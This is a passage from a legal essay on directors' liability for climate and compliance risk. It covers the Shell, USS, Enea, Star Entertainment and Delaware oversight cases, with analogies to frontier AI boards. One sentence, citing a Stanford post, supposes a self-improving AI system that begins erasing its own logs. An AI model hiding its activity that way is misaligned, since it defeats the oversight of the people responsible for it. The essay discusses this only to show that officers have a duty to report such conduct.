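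The comparison supports the view that this route needs willing regulators, since a change in the commission's membership was enough to stop a finished rule. It is weaker evidence about directors' liability, because the commission does not enforce the duty of care that directors owe their company. The rule would have given shareholders better evidence of what a board knew, but it would have left Delaware's protections for careless directors in place.

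## What happened when climate claims reached court

The duty that the Australian barristers had described was still almost untested when ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued the board of the oil company Shell in London on 9 February 2023. ClientEarth, which owned 27 Shell shares, brought a derivative claim on the company's behalf and accused all eleven directors of mismanaging the financial risk climate change posed to the business. It lost at every stage, and the case never reached trial. English judgments do not bind Australian courts, but the two countries' duties of care are similar enough that an Australian judge would probably be interested in the reasoning.

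### ClientEarth's case against Shell's board

In April 2021 Shell published an energy transition strategy with a target of becoming a net zero business by 2050. ClientEarth argued that the strategy would not achieve this. According to ClientEarth, more than 90% of Shell's emissions came from customers burning its products. Shell had no target to cut the total of those emissions at any point before 2050. It had promised to lower its carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, by 20% by 2030, but a company can do that while its total emissions rise.

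ClientEarth also pointed to 27 large oil and gas projects under construction, which it said held 2.48 billion barrels, while renewables and related businesses received only 12% to 14% of capital spending. It argued that if governments kept to the Paris climate agreement, some of Shell's fields would lose their value before they had paid for themselves. Finally, it complained that the directors had no plan to comply in time with a May 2021 order from the Hague District Court, which required Shell to cut its group's net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019.

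According to ClientEarth (2023), investors with more than 12 million shares wrote in support of the claim, including the British pension funds Nest and London CIV. Together they held about 0.17% of the company.

ClientEarth asked the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties and to order them to adopt a lawful climate strategy and obey the Dutch court. It did not ask for damages, so a win would not have cost any director money. The charity nevertheless called the case the first derivative action worldwide seeking to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk, in a later press release, *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023).

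### Why the High Court refused permission

When a shareholder asks for permission to continue a derivative claim, the judge first looks mainly at the shareholder's own evidence. The judge must dismiss the application unless that evidence shows a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side gave no answer. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Mr Justice Trower dismissed ClientEarth's application without a hearing on 12 May 2023. ClientEarth then used its right to an oral hearing, and he dismissed the application again on 24 July. Trower (2023) gives his reasons for both decisions.

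ClientEarth did win one point, as Trower accepted, for the purposes of the application, that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change. Shell broadly agreed, and by 2023 an oil company had no interest in contesting that. The parties disagreed about what the directors had done in response.

ClientEarth argued that the directors' general duties included six specific ones, such as duties to base judgments on a reasonable scientific consensus, to give climate risk appropriate weight, and to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's own targets. Trower found these incompatible with the general duties. An honest but unreasonable mistake does not breach section 172, the duty to promote the company's success, and he declined to add more detailed obligations to the duty of care in section 174.

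At the hearing ClientEarth changed its argument, saying the court need not question the board's choice of climate strategy and could simply make sure the board carried it out properly. Trower thought this illogical, because carrying out a strategy involves business decisions just as choosing one does. His reasoning is a problem for the 2021 update by Hutley and Hartford Davis, whose advice about keeping public promises resembled ClientEarth's new argument.

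Trower next objected that ClientEarth's evidence dealt with climate risk and hardly mentioned the other commercial considerations that Shell's directors had to weigh. ClientEarth had to show that the directors had no reasonable basis for believing that they were acting in the company's interests, but with this evidence it could not explain how they had gone wrong in weighing all the considerations together. He called that weighing "a classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere".

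Most of ClientEarth's evidence came from one of its own lawyers, who acknowledged that he had no expertise in climate science, oil price forecasting or accounting. Trower thought that accusing eleven directors of acting so unreasonably required expert evidence. He also found that there was no universally accepted method for Shell to reach its targets, which made it hard to say that the board had chosen an indefensible one.

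Shell's climate strategy, whatever its faults, protected the directors. Because they had adopted policies and targets, ClientEarth could not say that they had ignored climate change. Directors of a frontier AI developer could make much the same argument if the company had published a safety policy.

Trower also objected to the remedy. An order to manage climate risk lawfully is so vague that the parties would have kept returning to court to argue about whether Shell was complying. He thought those disputes might damage the company. A bare declaration that the directors had breached their duties would have no practical effect, and shareholders who wanted to express disapproval could vote at a general meeting.

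ClientEarth's motive also counted against it. Trower did not doubt that the charity sincerely believed the claim would benefit Shell in the long run, but he asked whether it would have sued if it had not been pursuing its own policy agenda. ClientEarth held 27 shares and was proposing an enormous and very expensive lawsuit, so he inferred that its real interest lay elsewhere. If so, the claim was not in good faith in the sense the permission rules require.

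The votes of other shareholders also weighed against the claim. Shell's strategy had won 88.4% of votes in 2021, and a progress report on it won 80% in 2022. Rival climate resolutions from the activist group Follow This won 30.47% and 20.29% in those years, but Trower read them as requests for more information and saw no sign of support for a lawsuit. He was also sure that no independent director acting in Shell's interests would sue the entire board on this evidence, and this alone required him to refuse permission.

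The reasoning on motive is uncomfortable because the large funds with substantial stakes in Shell wrote letters and left the suing to a charity. If judges regularly treat a small shareholding as a sign of an ulterior purpose, the shareholders most willing to sue will have the most trouble getting permission.

### The Dutch order, the costs and the appeal

On the Dutch order, Trower held that under English law directors owe their company no separate duty to make it obey a foreign court. In any case, the Hague judges had left Shell "total freedom" in how it complied. Later events have supported his caution. The order was enforceable in 2023, but a Dutch appeals court overturned it in 2024. The appeal judges agreed that Shell had to reduce its emissions but could not settle on a percentage, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the Dutch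 case, has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Terra Daily reported in May 2026 that a ruling should come in the first half of 2027.

ClientEarth then had to pay Shell's legal costs. A company that volunteers arguments at the first stage of a derivative claim normally bears its own costs, and ClientEarth warned that departing from this would discourage future claims against the directors of large companies. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, his costs judgment of 31 August, Trower (2023) thought the case unusual enough to justify an exception. One reason was that the claim attacked a strategy for the future, whereas most such claims concern past wrongdoing that caused a measurable loss.

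On 14 November 2023, Lord Justice Newey refused permission to appeal in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors* without a hearing because the appeal had "no real prospect of success". Under the court's rules, that decision is final. He agreed with Trower on every ground, but his wording leaves a little more room for later claimants. He wrote that directors have no separate duty to give climate risk appropriate weight, but that a court can still ask whether they unreasonably failed to do so and thereby breached their ordinary duty of care. He added that expert evidence would not be necessary in every case.

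### Pension funds and a gas company

Pension savers have more reason than most shareholders to care about the distant future. Mark McVeigh, a young Australian whose savings were in the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST), sued the fund's trustee in 2018. He said it had told him too little about its handling of climate risk and had not managed that risk with proper care. They settled in November 2020, shortly before the trial. REST publicly accepted that climate change was a material financial risk to the fund and promised to aim for net zero emissions across its investments by 2050. The settlement created no precedent, and McVeigh had sued the trustee company, not its directors. Four young Canadians are suing the body that invests their national pension plan for failing to protect their savings from climate risk, according to the trade magazine Your Expert Witness.

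In *McGaughey v USS*, two academics sued individual directors of the company that acts as trustee of the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the main pension scheme for British universities. The academics were members of the scheme, and one of their complaints was that the directors had no adequate plan for getting out of fossil fuels. Their case was already in court in 2022, which casts some doubt on ClientEarth's claim to have been first. The High Court refused them permission to continue, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in July 2023. A central difficulty was that the academics could not show that the lack of a plan had caused any loss to the trustee company, to which its directors owed their duties.

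In 2021 the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder advocacy group, sued the gas producer Santos, alleging that it had misled investors by presenting natural gas as clean energy and describing a path to net zero by 2040. The Federal Court dismissed the case in February 2026. The claim did not rely on directors' duties, and no director was a defendant, but a ruling against Santos could have established a breach by the company, which is the first step in a stepping-stone claim by ASIC against directors.

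Santos's victory went against the general pattern. Setzer and Higham (2026), in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation*, an annual survey from the London School of Economics, found that claimants have won more than 65% of decided cases about misleading climate claims. Courts are much more used to judging whether a statement was accurate than whether a whole business strategy was reasonable.

### The company that sued its own former directors

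Two Polish energy companies, Enea and Energa, set out to build Ostrołęka C, a coal-fired power station of about 1,000 megawatts. ClientEarth, a small shareholder in Enea, wrote to the directors in 2018 to say that the investment would breach their duties, citing rising carbon prices, cheaper renewables and the difficulty of finding finance. Legal & General Investment Management, a large British investor, also raised concerns. The companies went ahead. ClientEarth challenged the shareholder resolution behind the project, and in August 2019 a court in Poznań found the resolution invalid. Construction stopped in February 2020, and by May the companies had written off about PLN 1 billion.

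Poland's state auditor criticised Enea's risk management in 2021 and recommended action against the former board members. In December 2023 Enea sued those who had voted for the plant, and their insurers, for PLN 656 million (about $160 million). Shareholders later approved the claim with 87% of the vote, according to ClientEarth's *Polish energy giant sues former directors and insurer* (2024).

Enea's claim avoids almost all the problems that defeated the Shell claim. Enea itself is suing, so nobody needs permission to bring the case or has to defend the motives of a shareholder with a tiny stake. The decision has already been made, and the loss has been quantified. Enea is asking for money, which a court can award without supervising the company's strategy. The case also looks a lot like the one the barristers predicted in 2016.

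A ruling might still have little to do with climate. The Climate Litigation Database lists *Enea v. Former Board Members and D&O Insurers* as pending and notes that the case raises climate risk only indirectly, through things like carbon prices and financing. A Polish judge could treat Ostrołęka as an ordinary bad investment without mentioning global warming. The case is also unusual because companies seldom sue their own boards. Enea is state-controlled, and the defendants had left before it sued, which removed the usual obstacle.

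The case has moved slowly. Balczun (2026), Poland's minister for state assets, told parliament in April that the parties had exchanged written arguments and that the court had set a date for the first hearing. Prosecutors have been investigating the project since July 2022 without charging anyone. Energa had not sued its former directors, though it had summoned them and their insurers to settlement proceedings. Balczun also disclosed that one defendant had earned a total of about PLN 139,000 before tax for sitting on Enea's supervisory board. The claim is more than 4,700 times that sum, so if Enea recovers a substantial part of it, most of the money will have to come from insurers.

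### Has any court made a director pay?

Apparently not. As of December 2026 no court appears to have held a director personally liable for mishandling climate risk, in any country.

| Case | Who sued | Were directors defendants? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientEarth v Shell | Charity with 27 shares | Yes, eleven | Permission refused, appeal refused |
| McGaughey v USS | Two scheme members | Yes | Permission refused, appeal dismissed |
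| McVeigh v REST | Fund member | No | Settled in 2020 |
| ACCR v Santos | Shareholder group | No | Dismissed in 2026 |
| Enea v former board members | The company | Yes, with insurers | Pending |

Claims against directors are a very small part of climate litigation. Setzer and Higham count more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986, including 434 since 2015 in which claimants sued a company to advance climate action. Companies have mostly avoided liability too. When the survey appeared in June 2026, no court had ordered a company to change its behaviour or pay damages in the two most ambitious kinds of case, which seek compensation for global warming or an end to high-emitting business. A French court has since found TotalEnergies liable for failing to meet its climate vigilance obligations (Business and Human Rights Centre, *TotalEnergies found liable for failing to fulfil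 its climate vigilance obligations*) and ordered it to report emissions beyond its own (Ossom (2026), *French Climate Lawsuit Offers Window Into Next Round of Global Legal Fight*). The company's directors do not share that liability.

Setzer and Higham also report a newer type of derivative claim, which shareholders bring after extreme weather has hit a company. These claims concern damage that has already happened, so they are closer to Enea's case than to ClientEarth's.

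### Did the defeats change anything?

After the Shell case ended, the law firm Bates Wells thought ClientEarth should take comfort from having raised the profile of climate risk among directors worldwide. The Law Gazette, which covers the English legal profession, had been more pessimistic, writing after the July ruling that attempts to hold directors personally to account for their company's environmental impact looked "dead in the water".

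The evidence from Shell favours those who doubt that such lawsuits change company behaviour. By ClientEarth's own account, after the charity sued, the board dropped its targets for reducing oil production and cut its investment in renewables. High oil and gas prices probably explain most of that, and the lawsuit may have had some influence that outsiders couldn't see. But a board that feared personal liability over its climate strategy would hardly have weakened it during the litigation. More broadly, *Climate litigation boom makes states' obligations clear, corporate ones less so* (de Briant, 2026) finds limited evidence that climate lawsuits have affected global emissions.

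REST is the better example of a case that changed conduct, because the fund made public commitments it had not made before. But it made them to settle a case it might have lost, and a settlement is a weaker warning to other boards than a court defeat. Lawsuits can also provoke governments into protecting companies. New Zealand's government has announced plans for a law to shield companies from climate liability, and a bill in the US Congress would stop existing climate cases against them.

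ClientEarth claimed a partial legal victory, saying the High Court had "confirmed that corporate directors have a duty to manage climate risk". This overstates what Trower decided. He accepted that the risk was real and that directors must weigh the company's effect on the environment among other things, but he rejected every more specific duty the charity proposed. The safest reading is Newey's, that climate risk is one of the matters a careful director considers and that a court will step in only if no reasonable board could have chosen the company's response.

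That is a weak duty, but it is close to what the 2016 memorandum claimed for most companies. ClientEarth lost because it asked for much more. Nobody has yet tested the easier case, against a board that never discussed climate change and whose company then lost money because of it.

Campaigners' warnings can also matter years later, in someone else's lawsuit. ClientEarth's 2018 letters to Enea's directors did not stop the power station. But because ClientEarth objected in writing before the money was lost, the former directors will have trouble arguing in the Poznań court that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

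## Star Entertainment: executives penalised, outside directors cleared

While shareholders were failing to hold directors liable over climate change, ASIC had more success using section 180(1) against the leaders of a casino company. In December 2022 it sued eleven current and former directors and executives of Star Entertainment Group, which ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland, accusing them of mishandling money-laundering risks and, in some cases, making false statements to a bank. On 5 March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. He cleared all seven non-executive directors, including the former chair. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, calls the ruling the most significant corporate governance case of the last decade.

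### The junket and the bank cards

A junket is a business that brings wealthy gamblers to a casino, often from abroad, in return for a rebate or commission. Star's largest junket was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau, and Star gave it a private gaming room called Salon 95. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Junkets can attract money launderers, because the casino may not know whose money its guests are gambling. A casino that tolerates this risks heavy penalties and the loss of its licence.

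Warnings reached Star's executives in 2018. By mid-May, Bekier had read an email about Suncity's conduct. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, repeated his earlier finding that this email would have made a reasonable director suspect that something was seriously wrong. In July, Bekier received the full report from the accounting firm KPMG, which reported that Star did not ask junket operators or their funders where their money came from. He answered "Why not?" when a journalist asked him in August 2019 why Star still dealt with Suncity, which newspapers had by then linked to organised crime.

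China UnionPay, the Chinese card network, bans the use of its cards for gambling. Star's customers used them at National Australia Bank (NAB) terminals to fund gambling, and Star disguised the payments as hotel and entertainment expenses. ASIC says customers obtained more than A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019. When NAB asked about the cards in November 2019, Martin approved a reply that the judge called "badly misleading" and found she knew was false. In March 2020 Bekier read a letter stating that the transactions had no gambling component. He admitted in court that he knew this was untrue, but he had never asked to see what Star had told the bank.

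### What the board was told

The board papers for the July 2018 meeting mentioned Suncity and Salon 95 only once, in a May report by Bekier. In August 2019 the directors received a paper on allegations about Crown, a rival casino company. The paper left out what Martin knew about Chau and Suncity.

This mattered because Australian directors may rely on managers' information and advice without checking it themselves, unless they know, or would have known with ordinary care, something that would make a prudent director suspicious. Lawyers call such a warning a red flag, and directors must then investigate. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* stresses that the judge was applying settled law on this point.

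Bekier and Martin had many warning signs, but they neither told the board what they knew nor dealt with the danger themselves. The non-executive directors had received much less information, and the judge decided that it did not oblige them to enquire further. ASIC could not overcome this by arguing that a careful director would have acted on facts the real directors never had. That argument was irrelevant, according to the court's official summary, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026).

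ASIC also had to prove the particular failures it had alleged. The judge thought it had in several places overstated the danger as it looked at the time, such as the chance that Star would lose its licences. Elsewhere it had demanded more drastic steps than a reasonable director would have taken, such as ending Star's arrangements with junkets. Regulators later suspended the licences, but the judge was assessing what the directors could have foreseen in 2018 and 2019.

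The executives' defences failed. Bekier relied on the business judgment rule for the junket claims, but he had testified that he did not consider the matter. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* quotes the judge's view that a director who neglects safeguards without considering what they should be "has not made a business judgment". The judge held that Martin did not meet her duty by telling only Bekier and should have spoken up to the board. As company secretary, she reported directly to the chair, whom she met every week. She first argued that her duties as company secretary, general counsel and risk officer were separate, then withdrew the argument. The court held that section 180(1) covers everything an officer does for the company.

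### Cleared, but criticised

The non-executive directors argued that their board papers were so long and arrived so late that nobody could realistically read them in full. The judge rejected this argument. In *ASIC and The Star*, Hanrahan (2026), a lawyer, draws the lesson that a board must control the information it receives and insist on a form it can digest. Directors may use AI to help understand the papers, under a policy the board has agreed, but the judge warned against letting private reliance on computer summaries become normal.

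None of the seven gave evidence at the trial, and only the former chair swore an affidavit. The judge did not hold their silence against them. He relied mainly on documents, especially signed minutes, which showed little sustained questioning of management. One director, Mr Sheppard, once pressed managers about credit for junkets, and the judge remarked that this was exceptional. In June Lee added that clearing the directors did not mean he endorsed how the board had governed the company.

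ASIC failed to prove any part of its case against the outside directors, according to the law firm Ashurst. That is hard to reconcile with LSJ's statement that they "narrowly avoided liability". But the judge tied their success to the way ASIC had framed its claims, so another board that behaved the same way could still lose if the claims were better drafted.

### The penalties and the appeals

Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial. Gregory Hawkins, who ran Star's Sydney casino, had approved a new agreement with Suncity and kept what he knew from the board. Harry Theodore, later the finance chief, had failed to stop the misleading email to NAB.

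| Defendant | Outcome | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekier, chief executive | Liable on four of seven claims | A$700,000 | Six years |
| Martin, general counsel | Liable on all three claims | A$400,000 | Seven years |
| Hawkins, chief casino officer | Settled | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Theodore, chief financial officer | Settled | A$60,000 | Nine months |
| Seven non-executive directors | Cleared | None | None |

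Of the eight Star board members ASIC sued, only Bekier was found liable. The other three people who paid penalties were executives, who could be sued under section 180(1) because it applies to a company's officers as well as its directors.

ASIC had asked for a A$1.3 million fine and an eight-year ban for Bekier, and A$1.1 million and seven years for Martin. Bekier proposed a fine of no more than A$240,000 and an 18-month ban. Lee treated two of the four failures he found against Bekier as one because they overlapped, so the combined maximum fine was A$2.3 million. He said he would have fined Bekier more if ASIC had not agreed such generous terms with Hawkins and Theodore, since too wide a gap between their penalties would have been unfair. Martin's ban is longer than Bekier's partly because she did not oppose the seven years ASIC wanted.

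Bekier and Martin must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026), in *ASIC v Bekier*, a law firm's note, call that substantial for a case that had eleven defendants and lasted more than three years. They add that courts have usually reserved penalties as large as the executives' for conduct worse than negligence. ASIC did not accuse either executive of bad faith, which an oversight claim under Delaware law would have required, and the judge found no personal enrichment.

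It is unclear how much the two will pay themselves, because neither gave evidence about who had funded their defence or whether directors' and officers' insurance would cover any of it. Bekier's career suffered regardless. He told the court that recruiters had said the proceedings had ended his prospects of a senior job anywhere in the world.

Bekier and Martin both filed notices of appeal on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reported that Martin disputes that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board. One of Bekier's eleven grounds is that he did not need to ask for Star's correspondence with NAB. If he loses on liability, he will argue that his penalty is out of line with those of the executives who settled.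 The appeals appear to be pending as of December 2026. ASIC decided not to appeal against the decision to clear the non-executive directors, so an appeal court will probably not review that part of the judgment.

### The stepping-stone argument

In a stepping-stone case, ASIC has to show that the company broke the law, that a careful director would have prevented the breach, and that the breach exposed the company to foreseeable harm, such as a penalty or a lost licence. ASIC must prove the last point because a director is liable only for her own carelessness towards the company.

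That harm is easier to prove than it sounds. In 2016, in a case against the couple who ran the advice firm Storm Financial, Justice Edelman held that a company has a real interest in acting lawfully, even if a breach would go undetected and cost it nothing. One judge dissented on appeal in 2020, and some scholars want parliament to replace stepping-stone liability, but Allens describes it as entrenched in Australian law.

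Directors worried about how far their liability could extend, so the directors' institute AICD commissioned an opinion from two barristers, Michael Hodge KC and Sonia Tame, and released it in October 2024. In *Directors' section 180 duty of care and diligence & regulatory compliance obligations*, the barristers concluded that directors do not guarantee that their company obeys the law. Non-executive directors cannot study every rule that applies to a large business, but they need to understand its key legal obligations and monitor the main risks.

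The opinion also advises that if there is a real risk of the company losing a licence it needs, directors must guard against it, even if they think the regulator is unlikely to act and even if the company has not broken the law. Where a breach could be catastrophic for the company and a director ought to have seen this, failing to consider the risk may be enough to make the director liable. Hodge and Tame also warn that directors may need an independent investigation when the managers reassuring them could be implicated.

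Mallesons' *The duty of care and diligence revisited* agrees with most of this but argues that directors have no duty to question managers about compliance until a red flag appears. The firm still advises regular questions about risks that are critical to the business. The paper also discusses Paul Ryan, a director of the financial firm Dixon Advisory, whom the Federal Court cleared in November 2024 over a deed that affected a A$19 million debt owed to the company. Ryan successfully relied on his lawyers' advice, having read it carefully and checked that its factual assumptions were right.

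Mallesons says Star was not a stepping-stone case, because ASIC did not sue the company or have to prove that it had broken the law. That distinction is narrower than it sounds, because one of the harms the judge thought Bekier should have foreseen was that Star's Sydney casino would breach money-laundering law and face large penalties. The Federal Court penalised the Star companies for such breaches in October 2026, four months after it penalised the executives. *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the court called the breaches "egregious" but was reluctant to impose more than A$260 million.

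### Why knowledge decided the case

All eleven defendants had some responsibility for the same dangerous business, and the seven who were cleared had the power to end it. The court held personally liable those who knew specific, alarming facts and did not pass them on or act on them. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* quotes the judge comparing such failures to a watchman who "sees the sword coming and does not blow the trumpet".

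ASIC also did not have to show that the executives had caused a particular loss. Lee was not satisfied that their breaches had caused all the damage Star later suffered, and he penalised them for the risk they had created. A regulator's case is therefore easier than that of a shareholder seeking damages, who would have to prove the loss.

Hodge and Tame say it would be a mistake for directors to rely on knowing little, even though the result could seem to reward it, because directors must also inform themselves adequately and risk liability if they avoid information. The court accepted that principle in Star but found against none of the non-executive directors. To use it against another board, ASIC would need to identify a warning the directors had received and a question it should have prompted them to ask.

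At a frontier AI company, the equivalent of the KPMG report might be a safety test showing that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon. Executives who read the results and kept them from the board would be in Bekier's position. A non-executive director who had seen only a reassuring summary would probably have a good defence, unless something in the summary should have made her ask for the full results.

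## Delaware's oversight cases: ice cream, aircraft and software

An Australian court penalised two of Star's executives for carelessness. That would not have been enough in Delaware, where shareholders suing over a failure of oversight must show that the defendants knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI, both Delaware corporations, would probably face this test after a disaster. Since 2019 shareholders have met it, at least provisionally, in cases about contaminated ice cream and crashed aircraft. They failed in a case about hacked software, and that failure may matter more for AI.

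### Two ways to breach the duty

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, and Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. In his ruling, he explained when directors might be liable for wrongdoing they had not known about, but warned that this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

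The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they do not try to set up a system that reports risks to them. They also breach it if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which shareholders usually try to prove by pointing to red flags the board ignored. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. The bank in that case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million over failures to comply with anti-money-laundering law. Its directors still won, because they had approved compliance policies and received reports.

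*Stone* also confirmed that an oversight failure is a form of disloyalty, which a company's charter cannot excuse. A charter can excuse gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means conduct close to recklessness. Under such a charter, a director could be almost reckless about a catastrophic risk and owe nothing, but she would not be protected if she knowingly ignored her duty.

### Blue Bell and the 737 MAX

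Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept new investment that diluted its shareholders. A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

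Blue Bell's tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew of the results, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Before the recall, the only sign that directors had discussed food safety was a manager's remark that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of listeria in its products, but did not discuss it. The recall began four days later.

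Strine inferred bad faith mainly from the board's lack of a food safety committee, regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and a rule that managers must report on it. Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, so few questions mattered more to the company than whether its ice cream was safe to eat. He expected the board to "try" to have an oversight system, not to have one that worked.

The directors replied that Blue Bell complied with food regulations, gave its staff safety manuals and had regular government inspections. Strine thought this showed only that managers were following routine rules, at least nominally, and not that the board had any way of learning about food safety.

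Lawyers took the term "mission critical" from the case, and use it for a risk so central to a business that the board itself must monitor it. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the term to Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor had pushed the plane's nose down. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, found the shareholders' allegations "remarkably similar" to those in the Blue Bell case.

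No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. Managers had an internal analysis which found that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to the software would face catastrophe. There was no evidence that managers told the board about it before the first crash. About a week after that crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emailed the directors that the aircraft was safe. The board's first call about the crash was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay an investigation, and the second crash followed within weeks.

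Boeing's directors argued that they had monitored safety by following the aviation regulator's certification of the aircraft. Zurn thought they had followed it to track production schedules and revenue. She allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds, because the board had no reporting system for safety before the first crash and had then ignored that crash, which was a red flag.

Neither ruling found anyone liable. At this stage a Delaware judge takes the shareholders' specific allegations as true and asks whether most of the directors would then be likely to lose. Boeing's directors settled in November 2021, before any trial. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. The victims' families received nothing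 from this lawsuit, because the claim belonged to the company.

### How a reporting system protects directors

Those reforms helped Boeing's directors when shareholders sued again. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. The aviation regulator then identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit. Zurn (2026) dismissed the oversight claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August.

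By then the board discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers, covering inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and poor records. Zurn thought treating all of these as red flags would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, and others had nothing to do with missing bolts.

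The closest call was probably over "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a required step. In 2023 a report told directors that efforts to reduce false or mistaken stamps had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not treat this as a red flag, because managers were still working on the problem and had not told the board that it needed to act. Directors can therefore remain protected from liability while a known safety problem continues, if managers keep reporting that they are trying to fix it.

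The directors of NiSource, a gas company, had won on similar grounds four years earlier. After explosions around Lawrence, Massachusetts, shareholders argued that the board had no system for overseeing pipeline safety, but the judge in *City of Detroit Police Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022) found that their own allegations undercut that claim. The directors of a frontier AI developer with a safety committee and regular reports on dangerous capabilities would start from a position like that of Boeing's directors in 2026. If the board heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it, its position would be more like that of Boeing's board in 2018.

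### SolarWinds and the missing law

SolarWinds sold software that businesses and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which gave them access to customers' systems. The company discovered the attack in December 2020 and said it had affected up to 18,000 customers. Its share price fell almost 40%. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022).

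The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the discovery. A committee had heard one briefing, in February 2019, and the follow-up discussion listed in its slides never took place. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" for at least two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company of this kind.

Glasscock dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The board had assigned the subject to committees, and he counted the single briefing as an act of oversight, not a red flag. He said he did not need to decide whether directors can be liable for business risks, although people often summarise the case as ruling that they cannot. But he thought the claim was much weaker because the shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke the law. The Delaware Supreme Court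 upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* in May 2023.

SolarWinds' shareholders also cited guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock found that neither was "positive law" (binding rules such as statutes and regulations) on how a company must manage cybersecurity. This makes the Australian climate route hard to repeat in Delaware. In Australia, guidance from APRA and ASIC mattered as evidence of what a reasonable director would do, but a Delaware director can ignore sensible guidance without acting in bad faith.

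Some lawyers think AI guidance will carry more weight. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, argued in June 2026 that a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute NIST is becoming mandatory in practice, and that directors can be exposed to personal liability before their company starts using an AI tool. Adopting the framework could help a board show that it tried. But after SolarWinds, a board would probably not face liability just for failing to adopt it.

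### Officers, and a trial that ended early

Until 2023 it was unclear whether the duty of oversight also applied to executives who do not sit on the board. In *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that it did (Laster, 2023). Shareholders had sued the restaurant chain's former head of human resources for allowing a culture that condoned sexual harassment, and Laster found that they had alleged enough to suggest the executive consciously ignored red flags.

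An officer's duty normally covers only his or her own area of work, and a breach still requires bad faith. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post published by Stanford Law School, argues that a chief technology officer who designs a self-improving system would owe this duty for its safety. If the officer learned, for instance, that the system had begun erasing its own logs, he or she would have to tell the board.

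Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors in a separate decision because they had responded to the harassment once they learned of it. Star's case also separated an executive who knew from a board that was less to blame. But shareholders cannot always enforce the duty against executives. In the 2021 Boeing case, Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers itself.

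Almost none of these claims reach trial. Meta's shareholders sought $8 billion from its directors and officers, including Mark Zuckerberg. They said the defendants had let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which later fined Meta $5 billion. The trial opened on 16 July 2025. Yehonatan Shiman, in an article collected under *duty of oversight* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks it was perhaps the first oversight trial to involve a director of a public company.

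The parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg testified. Under the terms, made public that November, Meta would receive $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought. Because of the settlement, the court did not decide whether the defendants had acted in bad faith, and other boards got no ruling on how much evidence is needed to prove it.

### Must the company have broken a law?

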